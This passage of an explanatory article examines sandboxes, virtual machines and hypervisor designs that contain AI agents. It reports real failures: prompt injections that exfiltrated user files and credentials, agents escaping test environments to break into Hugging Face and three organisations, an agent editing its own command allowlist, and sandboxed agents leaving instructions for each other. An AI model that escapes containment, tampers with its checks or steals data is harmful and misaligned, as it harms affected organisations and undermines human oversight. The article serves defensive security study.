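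Chromium's security guidelines for models are stricter about relying on a model for security. Developers must assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, so they may not use a model to make dangerous data safe. The output has to go to a sandboxed process or take a simple form, such as a list of numbers. By this standard, Google can rely on the Critic only if no text from a web page reaches it.

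Chromium's guidelines also treat the software that runs a model like any other code. It is usually written in an unsafe language, so under the Rule of 2 it needs a sandbox if it handles complicated untrustworthy data such as images. Models whose only preprocessing is splitting text into tokens are exempt, because that step is simple. Under the guidelines, users should also be able to review any text a model writes for them before it goes to someone else.

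### Containers and virtual machines

The designs so far control what a model reads or which tools it may call. An agent that writes and runs its own programs also needs the kind of boundary that Amazon built for its customers' code. Anthropic uses a different one for each of three products:

| Product | Boundary | What a hijacked agent could affect or read | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
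| Claude.ai, when it runs code | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, which lasts for one session | The files in that session | Nothing |
| Claude Code | A sandbox provided by the user's operating system | It can change the project folder and read files elsewhere | Judge any command that needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user has shared, and any services the user has connected | Choose the folders and services |

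Claude.ai exposes the least to the agent, but the agent can't work with files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic's main concern there is to protect its own servers and keep customers apart, as Amazon's was with Lambda.

Claude Code has to work on the user's computer, with the user's programming tools. A process outside the sandbox decides whether a command may run outside it too, so a command can still get out because a prompt injection was persuasive or the user was tired. Anthropic now offers a mode in which a model approves commands instead of the user. The model wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using this mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

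Cowork does office work for people who may not know how to program. Anthropic did not think these users could judge commands they could not read, so it chose a boundary that does not depend on their approval, a virtual machine with its own kernel and file system. The user's passwords stay on the host, and each shared folder can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletions. An agent that took control of the virtual machine could still ruin the files in any folder it was allowed to change.

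At first, Cowork's agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine. This included the agent loop, which sends text to the model and carries out its tool calls. Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to make an exception for the agent. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and left the agent's code execution inside the virtual machine.

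Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can use. That is convincing for code the agent writes, but the loop also handles text from strangers, and a bug in it now affects a program on the user's computer instead of one in the virtual machine. OpenSSH's designers made the opposite choice, isolating the code that handled network messages.

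Anthropic also moved local tool servers, programs that connect the agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. Some had to communicate with a database or another program on the host, and updates to the virtual machine tended to break them. Users now have to trust these servers like any other program they install, although a company's administrators can decide which to allow.

Strong isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine for attacks. Administrators can afterwards collect a record of what happened, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as monitoring it live.

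### Guillotine

Most of these designs protect people from strangers who manipulate a model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that the model itself may be hostile, and capable enough to study its container and look for ways to escape. It proposes a new kind of hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, and special hardware to support it.

On an ordinary processor, a virtual machine and its hypervisor take turns on the same cores, the parts of a processor that execute instructions. They leave traces in the same caches, which made Spectre possible. Guillotine would run the model's software on separate cores with separate memory, and no wires would connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor could pause the model at any instruction, read or change its memory, and turn off its cores. The model's cores could not create or change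 executable code after starting, so the model could not rewrite its own program.

The model could reach a network, disk or graphics processor only through a port, which Mickens and colleagues describe as a capability that the hypervisor grants. The model would write its request in shared memory, and the hypervisor would examine it and, if it looked reasonable, operate the device itself. This design provides complete mediation and a record of everything that crosses the boundary.

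Guillotine also has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally through its ports |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some ports or keeps more detailed records |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports but stays on for inspection |
| Offline | The cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people must replace them before restarting |
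| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators would control the system. Three could tighten the isolation, but relaxing it would take five, in case the model had persuaded some of them to help. The hypervisor could tighten isolation by itself but never relax it. If it lost contact with the administrators' console, the system would go offline.

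Developers might not adopt Guillotine voluntarily if it made their models slower or more expensive, so Mickens and colleagues want laws that require it for dangerous models. Inspectors would check the equipment in person, and Guillotine's hypervisor would identify itself to every computer it contacted. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems so that models could not work together to improve themselves.

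Guillotine remains a proposal. The paper describes no prototype and reports no tests, and the design would need specially made processors. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that they are planning for models that did not exist when they wrote. Their design relies on a detector, part of the trusted computing base, to notice when a model is misbehaving. This is a hard problem, and the paper only sketches how such a detector might work.

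It is also unknown how much Guillotine would slow a model down. Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors, and Guillotine's hypervisor would handle every request to those processors. Network cards slowed down considerably when the IOMMU had to update its tables for each packet, and Guillotine's hypervisor would also have to examine the contents of each request.

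## Where have boundaries around language models failed?

Guillotine was designed around hypothetical ways a model might get past its boundary, but companies have since reported real failures. Anthropic described several in its own products in May 2026, and security researchers have found others elsewhere. In most of these cases, the boundary lacked something that Anderson or Saltzer and Schroeder had called for in the 1970s.

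### Settings that took effect too early

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. A project can include settings with commands for Claude Code to run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let something in the folder take effect before the user had answered. A programmer who opened a stranger's project just to look at it could end up running the stranger's commands.

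Complete mediation failed because the check came after the action it was supposed to control. In all three cases, Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat settings that load at start-up like a request from the internet, even though they are already on the user's computer.

The order of steps matters for file names too. A link inside a folder that the user has shared with Cowork can point to a file outside that folder, so Cowork has to find out where the link leads before checking whether the file is in the folder. Otherwise it could approve one file and open another, as in the "foo" example.

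### An allowlist entry that granted too much

Cowork's virtual machine can contact only the addresses on an allowlist, which has to include Anthropic's own servers because Cowork cannot work without them. Someone outside the company reported that instructions hidden in a file could get the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, let the files through because the address was on the list.

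Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as permission for the agent to do anything it can at that address, including things nobody considered when adding the entry. Tymshare made a similar mistake when it gave its compiler a licence for the whole SYSX directory.

The new proxy accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own credential, so it now blocks requests that use an attacker's account. Like a capability, this ties the address to a particular right to use it. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. The proxy therefore runs inside the virtual machine, where an agent that took full control of it might be able to tamper with the proxy.

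The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes a similar gap in a gym's booking system. An agent booking a class for its user cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The system let the agent use the cancel function but never checked whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI calls this a failure of authority, not containment, because the agent used only access it was supposed to have. A sandbox would not have prevented the cancellation, because it would have had to let the agent reach the gym's address.

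### A harmful instruction from the user

Prompt injection usually reaches an agent through a web page or a file. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested another route by e-mailing a colleague a prompt and asking them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary task instructions, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 trials of the same prompt.

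By comparison, Anthropic reports that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time on one benchmark. The rate rises to 5 or 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The tests differ in other ways, but Anthropic's injection defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had given the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same as Claude.

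The system violated the principle of least privilege. The agent could read the login details and contact an unknown address, although its task gave it no good reason to do either. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked, however the model interpreted the request.

Anthropic's staff then posted the prompt in an internal chat and discussed it there until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

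### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened after a shared service for downloading software made other internet requests on their behalf, so mediation was incomplete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents could also leave data for each other on that service, which let supposedly separate runs communicate.

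According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left some of Anthropic's evaluations connected to the internet, and Claude models that had been told they were offline broke into three organisations' systems.

Even a correctly designed boundary is little use if nobody checks that it is switched on. CoSAI recommends testing it before every run, for example by confirming that the agent's environment cannot reach the internet.

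### Which parts held?

Anthropic found that the established software in its products, including the virtual machine software, the system-call filters and gVisor, had been dependable, but the proxy its own engineers had written failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to how much longer attackers have been testing the established software.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If attackers made 1,000 attempts on the virtual machine and ten on the proxy, and only the proxy failed, the virtual machine would look much stronger. If they tried only the proxy because it was easier, Anthropic would have seen the same result but learned almost nothing about the virtual machine. The proxy's task was also harder, because it had to distinguish the user's uploads from an attacker's, while a virtual machine has to keep the guest out of the host's memory.

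OpenAI's package service was Artifactory, a commercial product for storing and distributing software, which OpenAI had used as part of a boundary. Long use gives some confidence that a product does what its makers designed it to do, but less confidence that it can contain an attacker.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. A table in the paper shows which of five principles each attack violated. Most attacks violated more than one:

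| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | ChatGPT's app sent a user's later conversations to an attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | A tool meant for testing could make all of Devin's files public |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed a model's output to the terminal without checking it for control codes |
| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | The coding agent Amp could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking |
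| Allowing for human weakness | 2 | A web page got an agent to run a harmful command using a trick that criminals use on people |

The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's descriptions of the attacks do not always match its table. For example, the table omits least privilege for the ChatGPT attack, and complete mediation and tampering for an attack on the code editor Cursor, although the descriptions include them. Information flow and least privilege are the most common under either count.

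Information flow probably comes first partly because of how the sample was chosen. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations, and most of them steal data. Least privilege might have come first in a sample of agents that deleted files or wasted money. Information flow is also a broad category that includes both secrets leaving the system and a stranger's instructions entering it.

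Still, a conventional sandbox does little about the most common problem. In many of these attacks, the agent had a legitimate reason to read the data and a legitimate way to contact the outside world, and the attacker combined the two to steal the data.

Amp's flaw is the easiest to recognise from older systems, since Anderson's first requirement was that a program must not be able to alter its monitor. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids this flaw by making its settings read-only. But OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that an agent could still plant malicious code in a project's supporting software, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox, so OpenAI also relies on training the model. The agent's output is a folder full of programs, which is much harder to check than the mail converter's picture.

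### Can a boundary hold against a capable model?

Some people conclude from these cases that a capable model will find a flaw in any boundary that is practical to build. Others reply that the failed boundaries never followed the old principles.

The most direct evidence for the pessimists' view is a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 specialised for cybersecurity. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent. The tester had expected the model to escape, but said that how often it did so, and how, "removed all doubt". Even features that looked harmless, such as a display, gave it more code to attack.

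CoSAI cites another test, in which nine models were placed in a sandbox with several layers. Some of them worked out on their own how to bypass its system-call filter. Newer generations of models did not find that route, and CoSAI suggests that safety training may have discouraged them from looking for it. It adds that anyone who can retrain a model can remove such training, so the sandbox has to contain a model that tries to escape.

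Both tests also offer some support for the optimists' view. An ordinary virtual machine emulates many devices that Firecracker leaves out, including a display, so its failure supports the old advice to keep the boundary small. The Linux documentation had warned developers for a decade about the exact mistake made with the system-call filter.

The Hugging Face incident is just as hard to assign to one side. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), by a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, recounts how the agents got out through the package service, the only exit OpenAI had allowed, by combining several previously unknown flaws. They used two more to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. Sending every request through one checkpoint gives little protection if the agent can take over the checkpoint.

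But Green also describes neglect. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages through the service in late May and did nothing. In early July, the agents sent so much traffic that the service crashed, and OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation continue after seeing models leave their sandbox.

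Anthropic's misconfigured tests support the optimists more clearly, because the models had no working boundary to get past. Hamit (2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*) reports Anthropic's view that no model had tried to escape and that the incidents were closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The models used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Their behaviour still affected the damage. One stopped when it concluded its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was probably real.

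The optimists explain these failures better. None of the boundaries met all of Anderson's requirements, so the failures aren't evidence that a capable model could defeat a boundary that did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this argument about the Hugging Face incident, but concedes that a sound boundary is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

That concession leaves the pessimists with a strong practical argument, because the services that make an agent useful tend to be large. Amazon's sandbox for agents, Strands Box, illustrates the problem. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how it sends an agent's commands, Python programs, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints, which allow only what a rule permits. The checkpoints share a history of the agent's actions, so a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent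 reads a customer's file, whichever tool it used. This would stop many of the thefts among the eleven attacks.

To make such decisions, the checkpoints have to interpret commands, programs and network messages, which takes a lot of complicated code. Marc Brooker, who also worked on Firecracker, acknowledges that this code enlarges the trusted computing base and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy. Firecracker could stay small because it didn't have to interpret what a customer's program was trying to do. Strands Box comes closer to complete mediation of the actions that matter, but its code is further from being small enough to check. The checkpoints also don't cover access to files that the user grants to the agent directly.

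A boundary around each agent also leaves open the channels that people want agents to use. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in the shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that e-mail, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between personal agents. That would provide the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Blocking those channels would make the agents much less useful.

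OpenAI has come to see the incident as more than a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better training could reduce how often a model tests its boundary. This is useful even if the boundary has to be designed for the worst case, because a flaw that takes thousands of attempts to find is less dangerous if the model seldom tries.

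### The attempts that nobody counts

None of this evidence gives a failure rate. Companies publish accounts of boundary failures, but they seldom report how many attempts a boundary stopped, and some boundaries don't log those attempts. CoSAI therefore wants sandboxes to raise an alarm when they block something. Without such alarms, an operator can't tell whether a boundary has withstood many attacks or no agent has ever tested it.

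Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to the three break-ins. That rate is a poor measure of how well the boundary worked, because it doesn't separate the runs that had an open connection from those that did not. If only 60 runs had been connected, for example, one in ten of them would have led to a break-in.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them, so a company that never searches its records will appear to have a better boundary than one that searches and publishes what it finds. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

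Outsiders have little chance to judge a sandbox's design. A Harvard researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) understands why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but points out that more people would find problems in a design if more people could look at it. In the 1980s, the Orange Book gave buyers a common way to grade operating systems. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder favours a grading scheme from March 2026 that scores seven parts of an agent's sandbox. Restrictions the agent can ignore score 1 out of 4 for strength, and those the kernel enforces irreversibly score 3. The scheme is still under review, and its scores are based on how a sandbox enforces its rules rather than how many attacks it has survived.
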